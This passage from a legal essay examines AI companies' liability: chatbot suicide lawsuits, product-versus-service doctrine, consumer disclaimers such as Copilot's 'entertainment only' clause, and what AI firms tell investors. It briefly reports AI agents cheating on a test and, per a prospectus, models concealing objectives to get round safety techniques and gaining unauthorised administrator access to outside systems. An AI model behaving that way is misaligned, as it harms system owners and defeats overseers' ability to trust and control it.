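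OpenAI answered in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also claimed protection under Section 230. If ChatGPT did count as a cause, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

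The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". He said OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. OpenAI said the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

The misuse argument looks like the weakest of these defences. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and if it was the sole cause of the injury. Otherwise, a jury can reduce the damages by the user's share of the blame. A company that prohibits people from using its chatbot for self-harm, or teenagers from signing up without their parents' permission, has foreseen that some might do so.

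The causation defence is more serious. A jury that reads a hundred suggestions to get help may doubt that the chatbot caused the harm, but may also ask why the conversations continued after 200 warnings. In their strict liability claim, the Raines argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

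The argument is still unsettled. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court, where the Raines sued, began coordinating similar claims from around the state so that one court could manage them before trial. There were twelve cases then, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, the newest from a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son had died (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), published that day, the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

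OpenAI made a related argument after a woman sued it in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. The company replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Similar reasoning protected the makers of Doom, but a chatbot company receives every message, so what it could have known depends on what its systems recorded and who reviewed those records.

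Even if a court accepts that an AI system is only a tool, a person or company is still responsible for it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not an AI agent, "accesses" a computer under the federal hacking law, though as Techdirt noted, it is hard to work out which person.

### Service or information: there was no product

American courts apply strict liability to products but generally not to services. A patient who sues a surgeon has to prove carelessness, but one who sues over a defective scalpel may not. Courts also generally exclude ideas and information from strict liability, a rule that helped the makers of Dungeons & Dragons and Doom in court.

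The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick and eat wild mushrooms needed liver transplants and sued the publisher. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The judges feared that people would stop sharing ideas and theories if they had to pay for every mistake, however careful they had been.

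The same court had earlier reached the opposite result with charts for pilots. Jeppesen, an American company, turned government flight data into charts. One chart showed the approach to Las Vegas from above and from the side, and the two drawings seemed to have the same scale, although one covered five times the distance of the other. An airliner crashed near the city in 1964, killing all 29 people on board. In 1981 the Ninth Circuit agreed that the chart was defective. Four years later it upheld Jeppesen's liability for another chart, which had accurately reproduced a dangerous landing procedure designed by the government.

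The judges in *Winter* compared aeronautical charts, which they called "highly technical tools", to a compass, and a mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

The line the *Winter* judges drew between books and charts is less clear than they made it sound. Someone who holds a mushroom next to a photograph is using the book much as a pilot uses a chart. The line is even harder to draw for chatbots, because the same program can discuss Aristotle and calculate a dose. The judges also used the word "tool" to explain why a chart maker was liable. A company that calls its chatbot a tool to show that the chatbot has no intentions of its own therefore helps the other side argue that the chatbot is a product.

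Courts have treated software inside a car or a medical device as part of the machine, but they have been much more reluctant to treat software that only gives advice as a product. In 2020 the Third Circuit considered an algorithm that New Jersey judges used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A defendant had allegedly murdered the plaintiff's son three days after his release. The court held that the algorithm was not a product under state law, because it supplied information and recommendations.

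Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* argues that courts are becoming more willing to treat AI as a product, and relies on the Florida ruling against Character.AI. Defence lawyers writing on Mondaq read the same case more cautiously and say it left open whether AI is a product. Legislators can end the uncertainty by redefining "product", as the European Union has.

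### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Calling a chatbot a service is risky for a company if that service requires a licence. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. She allegedly showed ChatGPT his letters, asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her, and got a reply that he had. She fired him and, according to the insurer, used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, including one with an invented citation.

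Nippon Life sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026. *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, practising law without a licence and helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process.

OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a person and has no "degree of legal knowledge or skill", as RTÉ reported. It also called ChatGPT "a helpful tool" that improves access to justice. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, criticises OpenAI for wanting both to praise the chatbot's legal work and to describe it as a predictor of words that can't give legal advice.

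The accusation is only partly right, because OpenAI can consistently claim that ChatGPT is useful and deny that it has knowledge. A book of legal forms helps people who can't afford a lawyer, even though a book knows nothing. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT uses no legal skill *in any degree* while also relying on how well ChatGPT helps people with legal disputes.

Nippon has also quoted OpenAI's account of how its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" and wrote that they had inferred facts and used them to cheat on a test. Nippon says this contradicts the description of ChatGPT as a word predictor. But the agents were a different system from the chatbot Dela Torre used, and engineers often use words such as "knew" as shorthand. The quotations do show how readily a company describes its AI in human terms when it isn't defending a lawsuit.

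Nippon's best reply is that it sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT. Nippon argues that if the chatbot is a tool, product liability law makes its maker responsible. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) also treats the dispute as a product liability case, about a system whose designers did not stop it from crossing the line between legal information and legal practice.

That route has its own obstacle because Illinois generally doesn't let people recover purely financial losses under product liability law, and what Nippon lost was money, mostly spent on lawyers. Nippon's unlicensed-practice claim avoids this problem, but the company brought it under a nineteenth-century statute written for individuals rather than the 1917 law that bars corporations from giving legal services. The case was still pending in October, according to Kalish.

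### Suing over design instead of content

Plaintiffs had found a way around some of these labels before chatbots became popular. The messaging app Snapchat once offered a filter that displayed a user's speed over a photo or video. In 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at over 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. Their parents claimed that Snap, Snapchat's owner, had negligently designed a feature that encouraged speeding. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted.

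Thousands of people and hundreds of school districts have since sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap using the same idea. They object to endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and weak age checks, and avoid basing their claims on particular posts.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the California state cases. In October 2023 she dismissed the product liability claims but let negligence claims continue against all the companies, along with a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed risks. *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024) refers to that decision and explains how Section 230 limits which features plaintiffs can rely on. In the parallel federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers instead considered whether each feature resembled a physical product, and allowed some product liability claims.

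The companies thus kept product liability out of the Californian cases, but this did not protect them. Negligence law applies to anyone whose carelessness injures someone, whether they sell a product, provide a service or do neither. The plaintiff has to prove more in a negligence claim than in a product liability claim.

The first of these cases to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or K.G.M., who began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she became addicted and that this worsened her depression and anxiety. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Beasley Allen, a law firm on her side, reports in *First Social Media Bellwether Trial Ends in $6 Million Verdict* that the jury also found that each company knew its design was dangerous, knew users would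 not realise this, and failed to give a warning that a reasonable company would have given. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share is 70% (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)).

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case the state brought under consumer protection law. The jury found that Meta had failed to protect children from sexual exploitation (Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026)).

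Neither verdict is final. Kuhl refused in June to overturn the Los Angeles verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July. Google said YouTube would appeal too. Meta also planned to appeal in New Mexico. It says teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

Six million dollars is trivial to either company, but thousands of similar claims are pending, and the companies have begun to settle. They agreed to pay $27 million to end the first federal test case by a school district, in Breathitt County, Kentucky (Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*). In August Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general that *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) calls a landmark.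 Eight of those attorneys general sued OpenAI two months later.

### Whether design and content can be separated

The companies reply that nobody can separate a feed's design from its content. An endless feed of telephone directory pages would not keep a teenager awake. If the scrolling harms people only because of the posts, a verdict about scrolling punishes the company for publishing those posts, which Section 230 forbids. A jury also cannot reliably work out how much of Kaley's distress came from the design and how much from the pictures she saw. Meta and YouTube repeatedly objected during the trial that her lawyers were straying into content.

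This argument is good on causation but weaker on duty. People go to a theatre for the play, but the owner is still responsible if he has locked the fire exit. Courts can ask, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Lemmon* and an Iowa judge did with Roblox, whether the company could have fixed the problem without removing or changing what other people said. It could switch off notifications at night, but showing fewer posts about dieting would require a decision about content. The distinction therefore works better for lost sleep than for a distorted body image, because pictures of very thin models may well injure a girl who sees hundreds of them, whereas a play doesn't usually injure the audience.

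Free speech is a separate obstacle, since a company may argue that arranging posts is an editorial choice. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content rules as expression, but it did not decide whether feeds that respond only to what users do are also expression. In August 2026 a federal judge in California held that algorithms that predict what will interest a user are not protected speech, and refused to block a state law that requires parental consent before children get feeds built this way (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*).

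The distinction between design and content is harder to draw with chatbots, because the design produces the words. Making a model less eager to agree with its users also changes what it will say to them. But plaintiffs need the distinction less, since they developed it mainly to avoid Section 230, and that protection is doubtful when the company's own model wrote the text. They still have to deal with *Winter* and the First Amendment. Claims about age checks are the safest, as in the Character.AI case. The Raines' claim that ChatGPT failed to end dangerous conversations falls between design and content, because OpenAI could have stopped the chats without rewriting any answers, but only by judging what the messages meant.

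## Disclaimers: "for entertainment purposes only"

A company can try to settle who is responsible for its chatbot before anyone sues, in the terms that every user accepts and few read. It can do this with a disclaimer, a term that denies a promise or responsibility the law might otherwise give the company. The best-known AI example comes from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

### What a Copilot user agrees to

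The terms for the consumer version of Copilot took effect on 24 October 2025. In them, Microsoft (2025) warns users that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", that they shouldn't rely on it for important advice, and that they use it at their own risk. Anyone who uses Copilot accepts the terms, even without an account, although American courts often refuse to enforce terms accepted this way if the user had no clear notice of them. If a user relies on a wrong answer and loses money, Microsoft can reply that it had warned against doing so. OpenAI used its own terms similarly when it blamed Adam Raine's death on misuse.

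Microsoft also gives no warranty, which is a promise about a product that the buyer can enforce. A toaster sold in America normally comes with an automatic promise that it will make toast, unless the seller excludes it. Microsoft doesn't promise that Copilot will "operate as intended", or that its answers won't defame somebody or infringe a copyright, so an answer that is simply wrong doesn't break any promise.

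Microsoft's terms make the user "solely responsible" for Actions, the tasks Copilot carries out on the user's behalf, and for their consequences. That is reasonable if the user gave a careless instruction, but the clause also applies if the instruction was clear and Copilot booked the wrong week. A customer whose human travel agent made that mistake could usually recover the cost.

Finally, the user agrees to indemnify Microsoft, which means covering its losses and lawyers' fees from any claim related to their use of Copilot. Suppose Copilot invents a criminal record for a user's neighbour, the user posts it, and the neighbour sues Microsoft. Under this clause, Microsoft could ask the user to pay its costs and any damages, even if the user didn't know the record was false.

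Copilot users also accept Microsoft's general Services Agreement. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes the version in force since 30 September 2026. That version limits a user's damages to one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free. It also rules out class actions and requires American users to take most disputes to individual arbitration. The Copilot terms set no limit on what a user might owe Microsoft.

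Microsoft has decent reasons for some of these terms. It offers Copilot free to people whose questions it can't predict, and it could hardly do so if it accepted liability for every answer. The warning that Copilot can make mistakes is also true. Thurrott's *Are You Not Entertained?*, a hostile commentary on Copilot, finds the terms more realistic about the technology than Microsoft's marketing.

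### What Microsoft told customers and shareholders

On 23 October 2025, the day before the terms took effect, Microsoft announced new features for the consumer Copilot, including help with health questions. It promised answers based on credible sources such as Harvard Health, and help finding a doctor. Six days later its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that 150 million people a month were using the company's various Copilots.

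On 28 January 2026, Nadella reported 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version businesses buy for employees to use in programs such as Word and Excel. He also said daily users of the consumer app had grown "nearly 3x" in a year. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* later cited that growth figure alongside the disclaimer.

The clause went viral in early April 2026. Android Authority's *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft had been promoting Copilot heavily for business. Microsoft replied that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's origins as a search companion in Bing. According to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, Microsoft said the phrase no longer reflected how people used the product and that the next update would change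 it.

The explanation is only partly convincing. Older versions collected in Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* confirm that the phrase goes back to the Bing chatbot of 2023, but they have "for entertainment purposes" without "only". Microsoft added "only" in October 2025, when it rewrote the terms to make them clearer. The next warning had told people not to use the service for "advice of any kind", and Microsoft narrowed it to important advice, so whoever made these changes had evidently read the passage. The same rewrite added rules for shopping and for Actions, and buying things through an assistant isn't entertainment in any ordinary sense.

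It is unclear whether Microsoft has kept its promise to change the wording. In mid-May 2026 its archive of past versions still didn't include the October 2025 terms, which suggests that they were still in force. The Services Agreement, which is separate from the terms containing the entertainment clause, changed on 30 September. Microsoft's *Updates* lists a renamed Copilot section and a clearer statement of which versions of Copilot the agreement covers.

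Many critics compare the clause with claims about the wrong product. Briefly's *Microsoft says Copilot isn't just 'for entertainment purposes'*, for example, contrasts it with Nadella's praise for Microsoft 365 Copilot in January. The October 2025 terms don't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot unless a particular app or service adopts them. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* explains that business customers have separate contracts, but still sees a "huge contradiction" in Microsoft's position. A company can sell one product for work and another for amusement without contradicting itself, although giving them the same name is confusing.

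This answers most, but not all, of the charge. The previous version of the terms also covered Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook.com for consumers, which people use for practical tasks such as writing job applications. The health feature is a better example because it belonged to the consumer Copilot and Microsoft announced it that same week. Microsoft couldn't consistently offer health information while saying that the product was only for entertainment, though it could consistently warn people to check that information with a doctor. Its reply in April effectively conceded the point.

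The distinction between the two products has since become less clear. In August 2026 Microsoft began moving personal Copilot users to an updated app that also opens Word, Excel and Outlook.

### How other companies word their warnings

Other AI companies warn users about errors without calling their products entertainment. OpenAI tells users that they rely on its chatbot's answers at their "sole risk" and must not treat an answer as their only source of factual information or as a substitute for professional advice. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, uses nearly the same words. According to ITPro, Anthropic warns that Claude's answers may be inaccurate and that its actions may contain errors. Google tells users not to rely on its services for medical, mental health, legal or financial advice.

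These warnings leave room for serious use. A person can follow OpenAI's terms and still ask ChatGPT about a rash, as long as they don't rely on the answer alone. Someone who asks Copilot the same question because they are worried about the rash isn't using it "for entertainment purposes only." Microsoft probably gained little from this stricter wording, because its Services Agreement had carried an ordinary warning about professional advice since 2024, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft*.

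OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also limited damages, to amounts higher than Microsoft's $10 but lower than the cost of a night in an American hospital. In their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic each limited their liability to $100 or the user's recent payments, whichever was higher, with OpenAI counting the previous twelve months and Anthropic the previous six. Google's American terms set the limit at $200 or a year's fees.

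### Walters v. OpenAI

A warning can help a company even against someone who never accepted its terms. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation.

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains the reasoning. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and the judge held that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have done so. OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate answers. ChatGPT had also told the journalist that it couldn't open the document he had linked to, and that the lawsuit was more recent than its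 training data. He could check the answer against the real complaint, he knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and he worked out within about ninety minutes that the accusation was false.

The warning helped OpenAI as evidence of what the reader believed. It didn't work as a contract, since Walters hadn't agreed to anything. OpenAI might well have won with no disclaimer in its terms, because the judge had other reasons to rule for it. The judge found no proof that OpenAI had been careless, partly because an expert had described its efforts to reduce invented answers, and Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damage.

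The case would look different if the readers had believed the false statement. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025, alleging that the AI summary above Google's search results contained a false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The summary's citations made it look reliable, and customers cancelled contracts. The company claims at least $110 million.

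In another case, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he told Google about false accusations for two years and it did nothing. Google answers that its chatbots warned users about mistakes. Neither case had been decided when the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote about them in 2026. The firm doubts that courts will let warnings defeat every such claim while companies advertise their AI as an accurate research assistant. Companies can call some of that advertising puffery, but "accurate" is a fairly specific claim.

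### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer to a customer who had good reason to believe it. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought ordinary tickets, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

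Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. In 2024, the British Columbia tribunal hearing the case took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to know that one page was right and another wrong. The airline had to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

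The Air Canada case didn't test a disclaimer like Microsoft's, though people often cite it as proof that disclaimers don't work. Air Canada also relied on the conditions attached to its fares, and lost that argument partly because it never gave the tribunal the relevant text. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

The two cases are compatible because the journalist had good reasons to distrust ChatGPT and could check its answers, while Moffatt was asking a company about its own prices. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes would probably have protected Air Canada less than it protected OpenAI, because a customer can reasonably expect an airline to know what it charges.

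### Third parties and consumer law

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. If a driver follows bad advice from a chatbot and hits a cyclist, the cyclist hasn't accepted a $10 limit on liability or given up the right to a trial. The same is true of Nippon Life, the insurer that sued OpenAI over legal filings that a claimant wrote with ChatGPT. An indemnity lets the AI company try to get the money back from its user, who may not have any, but it doesn't change what third parties can recover from the AI company.

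Someone harmed by a company's AI may have to take their claim to arbitration if they are also a customer. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 after Bing's AI summary merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. In October 2024 the court sent the case to arbitration, according to Quinn Emanuel. Arbitration depends on an agreement, so Battle apparently lost his public hearing because he had accepted Microsoft's terms as a user of its services.

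Courts refuse to enforce some terms even between a company and its own user. Under the general American rule, the seller of a new product can't use a disclaimer to defeat a product liability claim for physical injury. This gives companies another reason to call a chatbot a service, because courts are more willing to let customers of a service, such as a gym, give up claims for ordinary carelessness, though usually not for fraud or extreme recklessness.

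European law restricts disclaimers more. In Britain a business can't exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. Paid digital products must also match the seller's description, and the seller can't remove that duty in the small print. A company that advertised a paid assistant as a reliable source of tax advice could therefore be held to the advertisement, even if its terms said the assistant was for entertainment only. Courts in the European Union can disregard unfair consumer terms, and the EU's new rules on defective products will forbid companies from using contracts to exclude liability under those rules.

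These rules may explain an oddity in Anthropic's terms. A commenter on a forum post by lpcvoid, in *Microsoft*, noticed that the terms shown to visitors from Europe ban commercial use, even for a subscription called Pro, and exclude liability for lost profits or business. Consumer law mainly protects people in their private lives, so a company that can't exclude much liability to consumers has good reason to exclude business losses separately.

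All these protections are strongest for physical injury. An American who loses only money by trusting a free chatbot has much less protection, and a court may well enforce the $10 limit against that user.

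## What investors are told, and why the law allows both accounts

American law protects people who buy shares in an AI company far better than people who use its chatbot. Microsoft can try to limit what it owes a Copilot user to $10, but no company can use small print to escape liability for a false statement in its IPO filing. AI companies therefore choose their words for investors carefully, though they still tell investors things they would never put in their terms of use.

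### What the companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business to potential buyers in the initial public offering (IPO), the company's first public sale of shares.

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. On the cover, the company says it must balance shareholders' financial interests against developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The founders write in a letter to shareholders that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz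 (2026) concludes from the filing that the company's central plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

A prospectus must also list risk factors, the things that could make the shares lose value. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure whether they behave as intended. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a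 catastrophic accident.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company xAI in February 2026 and raised $75 billion in an IPO in June. It told investors that its businesses had a potential market of $28.5 trillion, 93% of it in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). The AI part alone approaches a year's output of the American economy. The $28.5 trillion is an estimate of what all customers might spend with all sellers, not SpaceX's own expected sales. Its AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

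In its amended filing, the *S-1/A*, SpaceX calls its Grok chatbot "truth-seeking". It describes Macrohard, software it is developing with Tesla, as "designed to be capable of fully emulating digital workflows", and believes it could "fundamentally transform how companies are structured and operate". The "truth-seeking" label is compatible with xAI's warning to users not to rely on Grok alone, because a system designed to seek the truth can still often be wrong.

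SpaceX warned in its risk factors that Grok's "Spicy" mode, which makes explicit images, and its "Unhinged" mode, which has a combative personality, could bring lawsuits and drive away advertisers, Gizmodo reported. The company also listed the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws as risks, according to MLex (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that xAI could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images. Four days after the IPO, a shareholder group complained to the SEC that SpaceX had never mentioned how many of xAI's co-founders left after the merger (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026).

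OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so it doesn't have to publish what it tells investors. In 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had forecast revenue of $125 billion for 2029. For years, OpenAI also published a warning that investors should regard their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI.

### What the law counts as a false statement

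Investors can sue over a statement only if it misled them about something that would matter to a reasonable investor. Puffery, or praise too vague to rely on, doesn't count. A federal court in Ohio applied this rule in *In re Upstart*, a case about a company whose AI helps lenders decide who gets a loan. The judge held that calling the model a "fairly magical thing" was only loose optimism. But the judge let investors sue over claims that it had a "significant advantage" over traditional credit scores and could "respond very dynamically" to changes in the economy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025). The grander claim was safer to make because nobody can check whether a model is magical, while anyone with the data can check whether it predicts unpaid loans better than a credit score does.

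Predictions have had their own legal protection since 1995, when Congress decided that investors were suing too readily over missed forecasts and created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements. An investor's lawsuit over a prediction fails if the company labelled the statement as a prediction and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Several appeals courts treat these as separate defences, so meaningful warnings can protect even a forecast that the speaker didn't believe.

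The safe harbor doesn't cover statements about the present, and it doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own case. Congress also excluded IPOs and companies that don't yet file regular reports with the SEC. That makes sense, because investors have little public record against which to check such a company's forecasts. In an IPO case, judges can still consider clear warnings under an older, judge-made doctrine, but the company doesn't get the stronger statutory protection.

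The Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for a false statement of an important fact in its prospectus, even if the company believed the statement. Shareholders don't have to prove carelessness or, usually, that they read the document. They can recover what they lost, up to the original offering price of the shares. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they show that they investigated properly. This is close to the strict liability that AI companies resist in injury cases, so a shareholder who loses money because of a false statement may have less to prove than the parents of a teenager who died.

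The law gives companies more latitude with opinions than with statements of fact, even in a prospectus. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company is liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about its basis that an ordinary investor would have needed to avoid being misled.

Risk factors protect a company because an investor who read a specific warning can't easily claim to have been surprised. But a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Facebook warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 an appeal court let shareholders sue over that warning. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal but dismissed it without a ruling.

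This may help explain the detail in Anthropic's prospectus. According to Mills, the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One of them used a password it found to become an administrator, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. If it had written only that its models might someday break into other people's computers, shareholders could have sued it on the same grounds as Facebook's shareholders did.

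### Why a company can argue the opposite in court

American courts have a rule against changing positions, called judicial estoppel. It rarely applies to what a company tells investors, so it seldom stops a company from telling them one thing and a judge another.

The leading case is *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001). In the 1970s the two states settled a dispute over lobster fishing by agreeing that their border ran along the middle of the main shipping channel in the river they share, and the Supreme Court approved the agreement. In 2000 New Hampshire returned to the Court and argued that the border ran along Maine's shore, which would have given it the whole harbour and a naval shipyard. The justices refused to let it make that argument.

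Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg described what courts usually look for before they stop a party from changing its position. The new position must clearly contradict the old one. The party must also have persuaded a court to accept the old position, so that accepting the new one would suggest that one of the courts had been misled. The change must also give the party an unfair advantage or unfairly harm its opponent. She added that these were not rigid requirements.

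A company that makes bigger claims to investors than it does in court will almost always escape the rule, because no court accepted what it told investors. The SEC didn't accept it either. Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The two positions also often don't clearly conflict.

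Judicial estoppel would be a greater risk for a company that won one case by arguing that its chatbot's answers were its own speech, then claimed Section 230 protection for them in another. Even that company might avoid estoppel, because some courts apply it only to factual claims, and whose speech the answers are is partly a legal question.

There is a good reason to keep the rule narrow. If a company's sales talk bound it in court, a judge might have to treat a chatbot as a competent doctor because a salesman had once called it one. An injured person can still use the sales talk as evidence, since American courts generally let plaintiffs quote a company's own statements against it. The company then has to explain those statements to the jury. But many cases never reach a jury because they are dismissed on a motion first.

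### One sentence in five places

If the chief executive of an AI company says, "Our system will do most office work within three years," the company's liability for that statement depends heavily on where it appears.

Fraud law applies to a private pitch to a venture capital firm, like the one in which Noam Shazeer talked about AGI, but the safe harbor does not, because the company files no reports with the SEC. The investor would have to prove that the chief executive lied or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money because of it. That is hard for a professional investor that had months to examine the company and may have signed a contract saying it relied on nothing outside it. A prediction isn't fraud merely because it fails. The risk is much greater if the chief executive also falsely says that the system already does half of the company's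 own office work.

The sentence is riskiest for the company in the prospectus, because shareholders needn't prove intent to deceive and the safe harbor doesn't cover an IPO. The company could defend the sentence as a sincere opinion under *Omnicare*, but it would lose that defence if it had hidden internal tests in which the system finished one office task in ten. Its lawyers would therefore rewrite the sentence, perhaps to say the company believes that the system, which it has *designed* to be capable of handling office work, has the *potential* to transform companies. SpaceX describes Macrohard in almost exactly this way.

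A year after the IPO, the chief executive can say the original sentence on an earnings call, when a company discusses its results with investors, and the safe harbor will apply. As the law requires for spoken forecasts, someone from the company will have opened the call by saying that it would include predictions and pointing to the written risk factors. In 2025 a federal court in California dismissed a case about a software company that had said it expected customers to turn to it more often as they built AI into their products. The judge found the company's warnings sufficient and treated "we feel good about our ability to compete" as puffery, according to National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025). Musk's forecasts about Tesla's self-driving cars are a well-known example of this kind of prediction.

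The company will leave the forecast out of its terms of use, promise nothing there about what the system can do, and probably add that the terms replace anything it said earlier. A customer who subscribed because of the forecast has little chance of enforcing it as a contract. Consumer law is a bigger risk for the company than contract law if it used the forecast in advertising, because the Federal Trade Commission doesn't accept fine print as a cure for a misleading advertisement. Even so, a prediction about three years from now gives customers little information about what they can do with the product today.

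Finally, a small firm lets the system run its payroll, the system pays everyone twice, and the firm sues. The AI company's lawyers argue in their brief that the system is an assistant that needs human supervision, and that no sensible business would let it work alone. A judge can punish lawyers for making unsupported factual claims, but there is plenty of support for this one. The firm generally can't sue the AI company for what its lawyers argue in court, and judicial estoppel doesn't apply.

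The contradiction may hurt the company if its shareholders sue over the forecast, because they can quote the brief as evidence that the company never believed the forecast. The company would answer that the brief described the present system and the forecast described a later one. That answer is reasonable in the first year but becomes weak as the end of the three years approaches.

### Where AI washing has cost companies money

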